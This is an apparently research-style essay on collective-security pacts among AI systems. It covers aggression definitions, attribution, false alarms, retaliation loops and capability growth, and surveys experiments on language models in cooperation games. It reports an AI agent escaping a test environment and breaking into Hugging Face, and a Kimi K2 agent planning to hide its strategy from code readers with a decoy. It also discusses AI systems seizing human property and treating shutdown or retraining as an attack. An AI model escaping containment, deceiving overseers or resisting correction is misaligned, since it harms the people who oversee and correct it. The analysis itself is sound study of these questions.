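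Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, had warned of this in 1927. He told the House of Commons that an aggressor would adapt its conduct to any test fixed in advance, making the definition "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty" (Hansard 1927). He also cited the Italian jurist Vittorio Scialoja, who thought that an aggressor with a little diplomatic skill would get itself attacked. In an answer a week earlier, Chamberlain had said he preferred to let a competent authority decide once the facts were known, because wars of aggression were easier to recognise than to define (Hansard 1927). His objection to rigid tests is strong, but his alternative did badly over Manchuria, where the League had no binding definition and was slow to find against Japan.

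The United Nations tried to combine a list with judgement. The General Assembly adopted a definition by consensus in December 1974, after four special committees had worked on it. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* treats the first use of armed force as only prima facie evidence of aggression, meaning evidence that stands unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may decide that an act was not aggression, for instance because it was not grave enough. The definition lists seven kinds of act, but even a listed act may not count, and the list is not exhaustive. A program could therefore apply the definition only if someone told it what the Council had decided.

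Negotiators also argued over individual items, and Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 UN introductory note, describes several of these disputes. Landlocked states wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their access to the sea. Others feared that a coastal state protecting its fish would be guilty of attacking a foreign fleet. The negotiators dealt with both points in notes to a committee report. They had the most trouble with armed bands. The final text covers a state that sends them or is substantially involved in sending them, provided their acts are grave enough. A government that only supplies weapons and money to a band across the border can argue that its support falls just short of aggression, although the 1933 convention would have counted it. According to Wilmshurst, the definition has rarely if ever guided the Security Council as its drafters intended.

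An attacker can also evade a numerical threshold. Suppose a pact responds to any attack that takes more than 1 from the victim. An attacker can then take 0.9 five times and gain 4.5 without triggering a response. If the members add up all losses over a year, the attacker can spread its thefts over several years or several victims. Adding up losses can also make honest mistakes count as an attack, since eleven border accidents of 0.1 each would exceed the limit.

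### Finding out who did it

Even when everyone agrees that an attack took place, they may not know who carried it out. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, struck in May 2017. Britain and the United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). A late penalty can still deter attacks, because the delay doesn't make it harder to confiscate a deposit held under a pact, but it can't stop an attack in progress.

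*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) estimates that one well-supported attribution takes an analyst weeks, partly because attackers plant false clues and reuse other groups' tools. It predicts that AI agents will do this work for many more incidents at a fraction of the cost. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) are more optimistic, concluding that suitably trained AI can solve attribution. They trace how security companies revised their views of who had attacked Ukrainian government bodies with destructive software in January 2022, before the evidence pointed to a unit of Russian military intelligence. They then used machine-learning programs and ChatGPT to analyse the clues. But they ran this test on one attack, after investigators had established the answer, so it gives little idea of what the same tools would have concluded in the first week.

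AI also helps attackers hide. Investigators recognise groups partly by their habits and tools, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these will look more alike as different attackers hand their operations to AI agents. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that an AI system can invent new methods and work around the clock, so neither its code nor its working hours identify its owner. If many more groups can carry out serious attacks, asking which government stood to gain will also do less to narrow the search.

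In 2026, an AI agent escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had no human author in the usual sense. Hugging Face contained it, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The connection emerged only when Hugging Face's investigation and a separate one at OpenAI came together. If both companies had belonged to a pact with the 1933 rule, OpenAI would have been the aggressor, because the rule makes no exception for unintended attacks.

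*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster way to trace such agents. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive signal, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent is about to read. Companies that host AI models then search their logs for the code within a narrow time window, and a match identifies the account behind the agent. A hostile owner could filter out codes, so the investigator can also use a particular combination of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. In tests on real agents, the codes worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to evade them, and the combinations survived attempts to rewrite them.

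The method fails if the attacker runs its own model or if the hosting company protects the attacker, and a government could arrange either. A pact could require every member to search its logs on request and treat a refusal as a breach. As with the test in the Geneva Protocol, the question would then be whether a member had followed the procedure rather than whether it was guilty. The requirement would not cover models run by anyone outside the pact.

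### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the members' sensors record a million suspicious incidents a year, from power failures to border crossings, and 100 of them are real attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other incidents | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

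Of about 1,099 alarms, 99 are true. If the pact responded automatically to every alarm, only about 9% of its responses would be justified. The detector is very accurate, but harmless incidents outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to 1, so its small error rate still produces more false alarms than there are attacks. If the pact worked well and only ten attacks a year remained, just 1% of the alarms would be true.

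As with inspections, a second check helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Adding an independent detector with the same error rates, and requiring both to agree, would leave about 98 true alarms and 1 false one.

The members can also accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms. In the example of the guardian and the attacker, the attacker was deterred if the probability of punishment was above 60%, so a detector that caught only 70% of attacks would be enough. If it wrongly flagged one harmless incident in 100,000, then 100 attacks and a million harmless incidents would produce 70 true alarms and 10 false ones, and seven responses in eight would be justified. A pact that aims to deter attacks should therefore require strong evidence before it responds, but one that has to stop attacks in progress needs to catch more of them.

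False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker is punished and *f* the chance that the same agent is punished if it doesn't attack. Attacking is worth 3 − 5*p* and refraining is worth −5*f*, so the agent refrains only if *p* − *f* is above 0.6. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% hardly affects this condition. But if enemies could frame an innocent agent 40% of the time, even certain punishment for attacking would not deter it, because refraining would not lower its chance of punishment enough.

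### When automatic systems set each other off

A mistaken response can also provoke another response. In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for a biology book called *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Both programs worked as their owners had written them, but each round raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy was eventually priced at more than $23 million.

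Retaliation follows the same arithmetic. Suppose two systems each answer any harm with *r* times as much. If *r* is below 1, an accident that does harm of 1 leads to total harm of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the harm grows without limit. But deterrence calls for a larger *r*, because a penalty has to exceed what the attacker gained. The guardian that loses 2 and takes 5 in return has an *r* of 2.5.

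A single pact can break the cycle of retaliation by not counting an authorised penalty as an attack. This works as long as the members agree on who offended first, which is already difficult in program games. Two rival pacts would each have their own finding and might treat the other's penalty as a new attack.

Financial markets offer the best-documented case of programs prompting one another to act at high speed. On 6 May 2010 a fund used a program to sell 75,000 contracts on the future value of American shares, at a pace set by the volume of trading. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. A safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

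Caldarelli describes a similar danger on blockchains, where lending programs automatically sell a borrower's collateral when its price falls too far. A wrong price from an oracle can make borrowers lose their collateral within moments. One remedy is to average the price over time. If the price is 100 for nine minutes and a faulty 50 for one minute, the ten-minute average is 95, and a program that sells below 80 does nothing. But an unusual price can be correct, as Caldarelli notes, and if the price really has fallen to 50, the average takes more than four minutes to drop below 80.

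### Slowing the response down

A pact can guard against errors by making its response gradual, delaying it or requiring people to confirm it. Each of these safeguards restores some of the discretion that automation was meant to remove.

A penalty of 5 could be split so that the accused loses 1 immediately and the other 4 only if an inquiry confirms the attack. If the inquiry clears 99% of the innocent, the 1,000 false alarms would take 1,040 from innocent agents in total, compared with 5,000 if the whole penalty were immediate. If it also confirms 90% of real attacks, an attacker still expects to lose about 4.6, which is more than the 3 it gains. But somebody has to conduct the inquiry, and members that trade with the attacker may put pressure on them. If the inquiry confirmed only half of the real attacks, the expected loss would fall to 2.97, slightly less than the gain. An attacker could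 also keep to small acts that gain 1.5 and bring only the first penalty of 1.

Delay gives states time to discover mistakes. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Under the 1933 convention, Russia would have been the aggressor whatever its excuse, because it had attacked another state's vessels. Britain and Russia submitted the case to an international inquiry, and Russia paid compensation. In the debate recorded in Hansard, Chamberlain listed the case among the great disputes that Britain had been willing to arbitrate.

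How much harm a delay does depends on the weapon. An embargo takes months to work, so starting it a week late makes little difference. If an attack could disable the other members' systems within an hour, a response scheduled for the next day might never begin. Members could immediately disconnect their networks from the suspect, which is easy to reverse, and wait before doing anything permanent.

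Human confirmation has prevented at least one disaster. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve many more than five, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had misled the satellites. Petrov used knowledge that was not in the system, and he was free to reject its warning.

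That same freedom would let a member's officials reject a true alarm because acting on it was inconvenient. If the detector catches 99% of attacks, officials must approve at least 61% of the true alarms to keep the probability of punishment above 60%. They would also see about three alarms a day. Ten out of eleven would be false, so officials might start dismissing them all.

The members could limit this freedom by reversing the default, as the snapback of sanctions on Iran did, so that the response would go ahead unless enough people stopped it in time. Similarly, the Geneva Protocol's tests for identifying the aggressor would have stood unless the Council unanimously set them aside. Chamberlain objected that this made the Protocol "an automatic machine". A reversed default prevents a few reluctant members from blocking enforcement, but it also lets a few hostile ones keep a mistaken penalty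 in force, and a single member could do so if stopping the penalty required unanimity.

### Strength and sudden growth

Even if a pact's findings are correct and its responses are certain, it won't deter anyone if its members are too weak. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which each side compares a peaceful bargain with its chances in a war. A bargain that suits both sides today may not suit them once one side grows stronger. The paper is about conflict between AI and humanity, but the mechanism applies to any members of a pact.

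Suppose each of ten members has a strength of 1. If one member grows to strength *a* and attacks the other nine, it wins with probability *a*/(*a* + 9). Victory is worth 20 to it and defeat loses it 10, so an attack is worth 30*a*/(*a* + 9) − 10 on average:

| Attacker's strength | Chance of winning | Average value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −7 |
| 3 | 25% | −2.5 |
| 4.5 | 33% | 0 |
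| 9 | 50% | 5 |

Once a system's strength passes 4.5, it gains by attacking even though all nine others are certain to respond. A system that doubled its strength every three months while the others' strength stayed the same would reach that point in about six and a half months. No member would have broken the pact or changed its code. The other nine's commitments would then no longer deter an attack, but would still force them to go to war if one happened.

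Goldstein gives reasons to expect such growth from AI: more data and computing power tend to improve capabilities, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may improve themselves. He also points out that capabilities are hard to measure, which can cause war even when the balance hasn't changed enough to justify it. A member of strength 3 that believed it had reached 5 would expect to gain about 0.7 by attacking, but would lose 2.5 on average.

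Self-binding is a partial answer, because a member whose every action passes through a gate that forbids attacks could remain safe for the others however strong it became. But the gate would then have to constrain a system far more capable than the gate's builders, and if it failed, the other members could no longer rely on deterrence.

Goldstein's proposals include better measurement and a cap on increases in capability. A pact could adopt such a cap by making growth a trigger, for example by cutting off a member's supply of chips when its strength reached 3. In the example above, the others would have less than two months between that trigger and the point at which attacking became worthwhile. The trigger would also need its own oracle, a reliable test of capability. If the member's strength jumped from 2 to 5 between two tests, it would pass both the cap and the point at which attacking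 became worthwhile before anyone could respond.

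## What experiments with language models show

A pact's members have to understand its rules well enough to join, read one another's commitments and carry them out. Language models are the closest thing to such members that exists today. Since 2025 researchers have had them play games where they can spend points to punish free-riders, sign contracts or read one another's programs. Only points are at stake, and the models are much weaker than the systems a pact would have to restrain. The most useful results are therefore about the direction in which behaviour changes as models become more capable, and when someone else guarantees enforcement.

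### Paying to punish

Punishing an aggressor lowers the punisher's payoff, so states left it to one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choice. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. When all seven agents were in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

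Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Spending 1 token took 3 from another member or gave it 1. Members of the other group could do neither. Full cooperation yielded 52 tokens per agent and universal free-riding 40. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment with a similar design:

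| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, mostly contributed less than the other models. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its written reasoning described giving nothing as the way to maximise its payoff where nobody could impose sanctions.

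Llama matched the human contributions with almost no punishment. This is only limited reassurance for a pact, because the rewards worked among agents that were already willing to contribute. An aggressor can ignore rewards if it gains more from attacking than the others would give it to behave. The evidence on reasoning is also thin for some models, since o1-preview and the high-reasoning o3-mini were each tested in only one run.

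Punishment also has to fall on the right target. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through a ten-round game in groups of four. In the human experiment that the game was based on, the chance to punish raised contributions. It did not raise them for models of any size, and the models often punished those who had contributed most. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did target low contributors, but contributions still did not improve. More capable models probably target punishment better, so the poor targeting seen here is a poor guide to stronger systems.

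In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents bid repeatedly for shares of a fixed resource. Two agents that both bid 0.5 earned 0.5 each, while two that both bid 0.1 split the same resource and earned 0.9 each. The prompt recommended low bids and retaliation against anyone who exploited them, and the agents learned to cooperate. But they stopped punishing in the last round, reasoning that a penalty could no longer influence anyone. Greater ability may not fix this failure. The guardian that lets a completed attack pass reasons the same way, and an attack large enough to test a pact could well be the last round for its victim.

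Yao and colleagues found that cooperation in larger groups also depended on whether the agents could see what each one had done. When the agents saw only totals, they did not reach the best joint outcome. Members of a pact would have the same problem if they knew that someone was breaking the sanctions but not who.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often groups of GPT, Claude and Llama agents broke non-binding commitments over ten rounds. In a public-goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and Claude agents broke all of them. By the tenth round, the rates had fallen to 5% for GPT and 8% for Claude. This improvement is of limited use to a pact, which may have to work the first time. Good behaviour in one game also did not carry over to another. Llama agents broke 10% of their commitments in a game about a shared resource and 98% in one about a shared restaurant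 bill. A pact member's record in trade disputes might therefore be a poor guide to its conduct in a war.

These experiments used different models and prompts, so they can't show that ability itself causes free-riding. But they suggest that a system which calculates well and maximizes its own score will punish only when doing so increases that score. That strengthens the case for binding systems in advance, so that they can't choose whether to punish.

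### Agreeing to be bound

Would such systems accept a device that removes it? Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, made the broadest comparison so far. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told every model to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return) and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the lower bidder does better. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions, under four mechanisms:

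- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round and see a record of what the new partner did before. In a fuller version they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation.* A player can hand its move to a mediator. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has handed over their moves.
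- *Contracts.* Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

Mediation is close to the strict rule in the pact of ten, because a mediator can cooperate for everyone if all have delegated and defect otherwise. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation, the averages were as follows:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
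|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including those that didn't reason step by step. The free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed is therefore no longer confined to reasoning models.

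The last column comes from a simulation in which models with above-average payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the one model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the models that handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. This is the most encouraging result for a pact among stronger systems, because it suggests that competition favours binding agreements once they are available. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models and did not produce new ones that searched for loopholes.

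The results on reputation are a reason not to rely on it as a substitute. The models cooperated less when they knew how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, although in theory this information should help by distinguishing a partner that defected out of greed from one that was punishing a defector. They also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

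The models wrote the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, all voted on the proposals, and they played the game under the winning one. In the public-goods game, a good contract has to make contributing worthwhile for each player. Each of three players has 1 point and can keep it or put it into a fund, which pays every player 0.5 for each point contributed. A player who contributes therefore loses 0.5, although all three end with 1.5 if everyone contributes and with 1 if nobody does. If a contract makes anyone who keeps the point pay 0.3 to each of the others, that player saves 0.5 but loses 0.6, so contributing is better whatever the others do.

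In this game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time and those of the other models between 50% and 67%. Proposed mediators made delegation an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game. They did markedly worse in the public-goods game, which is the closest of the four games to collective security.

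Bad drafts did little harm because one good proposal was usually enough. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all players accepted the winning contract at even higher rates. Members of a real pact could also choose the best of several drafts, but writing them would be harder because, unlike the models, they wouldn't know every possible action and its payoff.

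The contracts that models accepted sometimes favored one side. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. A system that negotiates badly could join a stable pact and still bear much of the burden.

The experimenters' software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan. No model could sign and then refuse to pay, and no owner could replace a model halfway through. *CoopEval* therefore tests whether models are willing and able to use binding devices, and it finds that they largely are. It provides no evidence that a gate, a deposit or a trained disposition would bind a powerful system. Its games have at most three players, so they barely test the temptation to stay outside a large pact while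 enjoying its protection.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) dealt more directly with the practical problem of turning an agreement into something a machine can execute. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each mostly holds chips of one colour, so each often needs the other's chips to move. In one version, an agent can promise chips and then not hand them over. In others, the agents first negotiate a contract, and a second model either turns it into code that transfers the chips automatically or rereads the whole negotiation every turn to decide whether the contract covers a move. Contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

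In the code version, an agent that owes a chip and has none left is penalized with a score of zero for the whole game, whatever the reason. A pact that treated genuine breakdowns as refusals would work the same way. The models also did poorly on boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, which is the position of a strong and a weak member of a pact.

Binding mechanisms have withstood some deliberate sabotage. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and consuming a unit of another agent's good raised it by 3, but agents could accept goods and send nothing back. Ng and Shen introduced up to 16 disruptive agents and compared eight arrangements, including voluntary sanctions, contracts with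 a penalty for breach, and a mediator whose rules the agents had voted on. Mediation held up best. They then rewrote the attackers' instructions six times, and the most damaging version lowered the honest agents' payoffs by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse. A real aggressor would try to bribe the mediator or break into it, but these attackers could not, because the mediator was part of the simulation.

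### Reading and writing conditional programs

In a program game, agents have no outside enforcer and depend on what they can learn from one another's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' revealing names, and 84.2% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. The models therefore followed the programs' logic and did not just recognise famous strategies by name. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

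With the payoffs used earlier, an inspector that caught 88% of disguised traitors would deter betrayal only if an undetected betrayal gained less than about 17, which is low for collective security. The test was also easier than a pact's inspection would be, because the programs averaged 76 lines and nobody had written them to fool a reader. It covered only whether a program would leave a cooperator in peace, whereas the members of a pact need to know whether it would act against an attacker. Newer models can sometimes prove what a small program will do instead of predicting it, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues.

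Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents submitted a program that could read the opponent's current code while it played. Before writing the next one, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results. The researchers told the agents to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively and without deceit, or to do so using deception wherever that helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players gather coins on a small grid. A player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2.

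Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what the opponent had just done, and sometimes copied its logic. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints (code meant to mislead) with any frequency. Agents whose only objective was points mixed attack and defence. After the first stage, about 90% of the programs reacted to the opponent's previous program.

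One deceptive Kimi K2 agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while hiding this from anyone who read the code. It intended to add a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, give the simulation code harmless names, and include a comment calling the program a slightly improved greedy method. The finished program contained the simulation and the harmless names but neither the decoy nor the comment, so a careful reader could have seen what it did. Kimi K2 evidently planned the deception better than it carried it out, and it would be unwise to expect a more capable system to have the same weakness.

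Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents and exploited cooperative agents only moderately. In simulated populations where successful types spread, plain score-maximisers displaced both other types in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. These results are less favourable than the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, in which every mixture of the basic library reached full cooperation. For a pact, they mean that honest members might withstand deceivers without ever displacing them.

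The programs also used transparency less than the theory would suggest. They read the opponent's code mostly in the first stage, and then relied mainly on the record of play. This is sensible in a repeated game with small stakes, because an agent that misjudges its opponent can correct the mistake at the next stage. When a member of a pact is attacked, the other members have no earlier rounds to learn from.

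Another test addressed the old weakness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. The researchers asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that would cooperate with similar code, without letting the agents coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Once both had cooperated, they continued to do so in 305 of 306 cases. Separately written commitments can therefore be compatible in practice as well as in theory, at least when the agents writing them use the same model and have the same instructions.

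*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model reads the other agent's program, writes a response, and revises it using the score and any error messages. The method worked on several coordination games and on a task in which agents gather food together. Players in such games benefit from coordinating, so these results don't show whether a conditional program would hold up when agents have a strong incentive to defect.

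### When enforcement rules collide

Members could also write their commitments in ordinary language and let a model interpret them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested this with nine short documents, each describing when its owner would share. In each round one player, the dictator, has 60 points and either splits them equally or takes them all. A model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's rule requires.

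Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were mostly about how to treat players according to their conduct towards others, such as whether a rule rewarded defectors and so deserved punishment itself. A pact's judges would face that question whenever they had to decide who had failed to enforce. Safety filters also wrongly blocked eight of Fable 5's rounds, all involving the same harmless document, and an older model had to replace it. An attacker who found a phrase that triggered such filters could block a pact's judge in the same way.

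Promises to share only with those who would share in return are circular, and the judges resolved the circularity in favour of sharing. Löb's theorem guarantees that outcome for proof-based programs, but here it depends on how the judging model tends to interpret such promises. Members that rely on plain language would have to commit to a particular judging model as well as a particular text.

A player that shared with exactly those players who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for one that always shared and 40.4 for one that always took. The payoffs favour this result because Glass values each extra point less than the one before, so the recipient loses about five times as much from a refusal as the giver loses by sharing.

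Two rules that both punish exploitation can conflict. Players following the first rule take from defectors and from anyone who shares with them. Players following the second treat each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Unconditional sharers also share with defectors, so first-rule players take from them. Second-rule players punish first-rule players for this, and first-rule players retaliate. In simulated populations under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with the first rule established and the unconditional sharers practically gone. In the other 20%, the second rule became established and the sharers survived.

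Nine documents by one author can't show which rule would prevail among advanced systems. But a clause that counts a member as an abstainer if it doesn't punish abstainers is the same kind of rule as the first. Two groups that both wanted aggression punished could bind themselves to different versions of this clause, and each would then have to punish the other.

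## Whether such a pact would protect humans

Members of a pact enforce whatever rule they have bound themselves to. "Respond to any attack on a member" and "respond to any attack on a member or a human" are about equally easy to write, but only the second obliges members to help a town that one of them has seized. Self-binding can make either rule credible. Which rule AI systems adopt depends on their goals and on who holds power when they write it.

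Humans are in a weak position to join such a pact. The members of the pact of ten want others to join because each member that acts gives every member 1 point. If humans can't help with enforcement, admitting them gives the members more to defend without making them stronger. Humans also couldn't read and respond to the commitments of much more capable systems. The case for including humans therefore has to rest on something other than what they can contribute.

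### The fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared humans among far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson expected humans to live comfortably on their savings if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans.

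*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, gives AI systems a reason to use the same law as humans. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the weaker party in smaller conflicts, which is close to collective security. A majority could still rob a minority, but it would then be a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of its members would have to worry about being robbed next.

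Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, builds on this fear in *The case for AI property rights*. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he imagines a world with weak A systems, stronger B systems and very strong C systems, where humans no longer do useful work but live off their property. If the AI systems took that property because humans had become useless, the A systems would expect to lose their own once progress made them useless too.

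Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that the A systems could draw a line between those who still contribute and those who don't. Assadi replied that the A systems would one day stop contributing too, and would have saved up property by then. Assadi's argument works if AI progress continues and every system expects to become obsolete.

Suppose ten AI systems each own property worth 20, and each could gain 1 by joining the others in taking everything humans own. If joining adds *q* to a system's chance of later being robbed of its property, the system expects to lose 20*q*, so it refrains when *q* is above 5%. If humans own only a tenth as much, each system would gain 0.1 and refrain when *q* is above 0.5%, so having little to steal would give humans some protection.

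Verifiable self-binding undermines this argument. Assadi's case depends on AI systems having to predict each other's conduct from past behaviour, because only then would a precedent frighten them. He doubts that sharing source code would remove the need for such predictions, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. But systems that could verifiably bind themselves could agree never to rob one another, then rob humans, and *q* would stay close to zero. A more effective pact among AI systems would therefore leave them with less need to spare humans for their own safety.

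*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI systems that can inspect each other's minds don't have to treat theft from humans as a sign of general dishonesty. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

The fear of being next protects humans better if binding is imperfect and no obvious line separates humans from AI systems. If binding left *q* at 1%, each system would expect to lose 0.2, which outweighs a gain of 0.1 but not a gain of 1. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clean division makes robbery easier, because everyone on the stronger side expects the rest to join in and a single exclusion looks like a special case. It therefore favours a wide range of robots and human–robot mixtures, all under the same laws. American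 law protected property well for generations while permitting slavery, so an exclusion with a clear boundary can last a long time without spreading to those the law protects.

Filan applied the argument to how people treat pigs. If people spared weaker creatures in the hope that stronger ones would later spare them, they might stop killing pigs now that AI is advancing. Assadi answered that animals don't follow any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how AI might one day judge them, whereas AI systems will know that stronger successors are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, who have considered this, still eat meat.

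Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. In his model, under fairly weak conditions, a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as possible still leaves some resources untaken. He draws partly on the idea that a ruler with a stake in everything a society produces gains by leaving people enough to produce with. That reason weakens if humans produce almost nothing, and a system that doesn't take everything may still take most of it.

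### Writing the rule while humans hold power

Humans could settle whether the pact protects them while they still own the computers and train the systems. They could write a rule protecting humans into the first members' gates and deposits, or train those members to follow it, as with treaty-following AI.

Humans could also give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that current law traps humans and AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other. Giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides trade in small, repeated steps and give both something to lose. Salib says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that agents without cooperative options are left with the uncooperative one. Unlike Assadi's approach, this one relies on humans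 having something to trade.

A rule that covers both sides would also bind humans, so the pact would have to settle whether switching off or retraining an AI system counts as an attack. If it does, humans lose their main way of correcting a dangerous system. If it doesn't, the AI members have no protection against the attack they have most reason to fear, and may see little point in a common rule. Assadi conceded that his argument becomes much weaker if humans go around killing AI systems.

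Whether such a pact would protect humans also depends heavily on which systems come together first. A reader replying to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* predicts that partly aligned systems will form a coalition around humanity, and that misaligned ones may form another in response. If the first coalition is stronger, it can make protecting humans a condition of joining.

### Reay's posse

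Reay worked out such a coalition in a series of essays in 2018. In *Trustworthy Computing*, a "posse" of AI systems admits newcomers on inspected terms and acts together against any system that seizes computers to improve itself as fast as it can. The members run on a shared, transparent network, where four kinds of program keep order:

- The Gateway decides which programs may run, using a mechanical formula that the members and humanity have agreed on.
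- The Watcher looks for AI systems running outside the network.
- A Monitor reads the inner workings of one member and checks that it meets the agreed standards.
- A Sheriff investigates a suspected rogue, proposes a response for the members to confirm, and carries it out.

A newcomer joins as follows:

1. The newcomer and the existing members examine the code of a new Monitor, which has a fixed budget and lifespan.
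2. Once all of them have signed their approval, the Gateway starts the Monitor.
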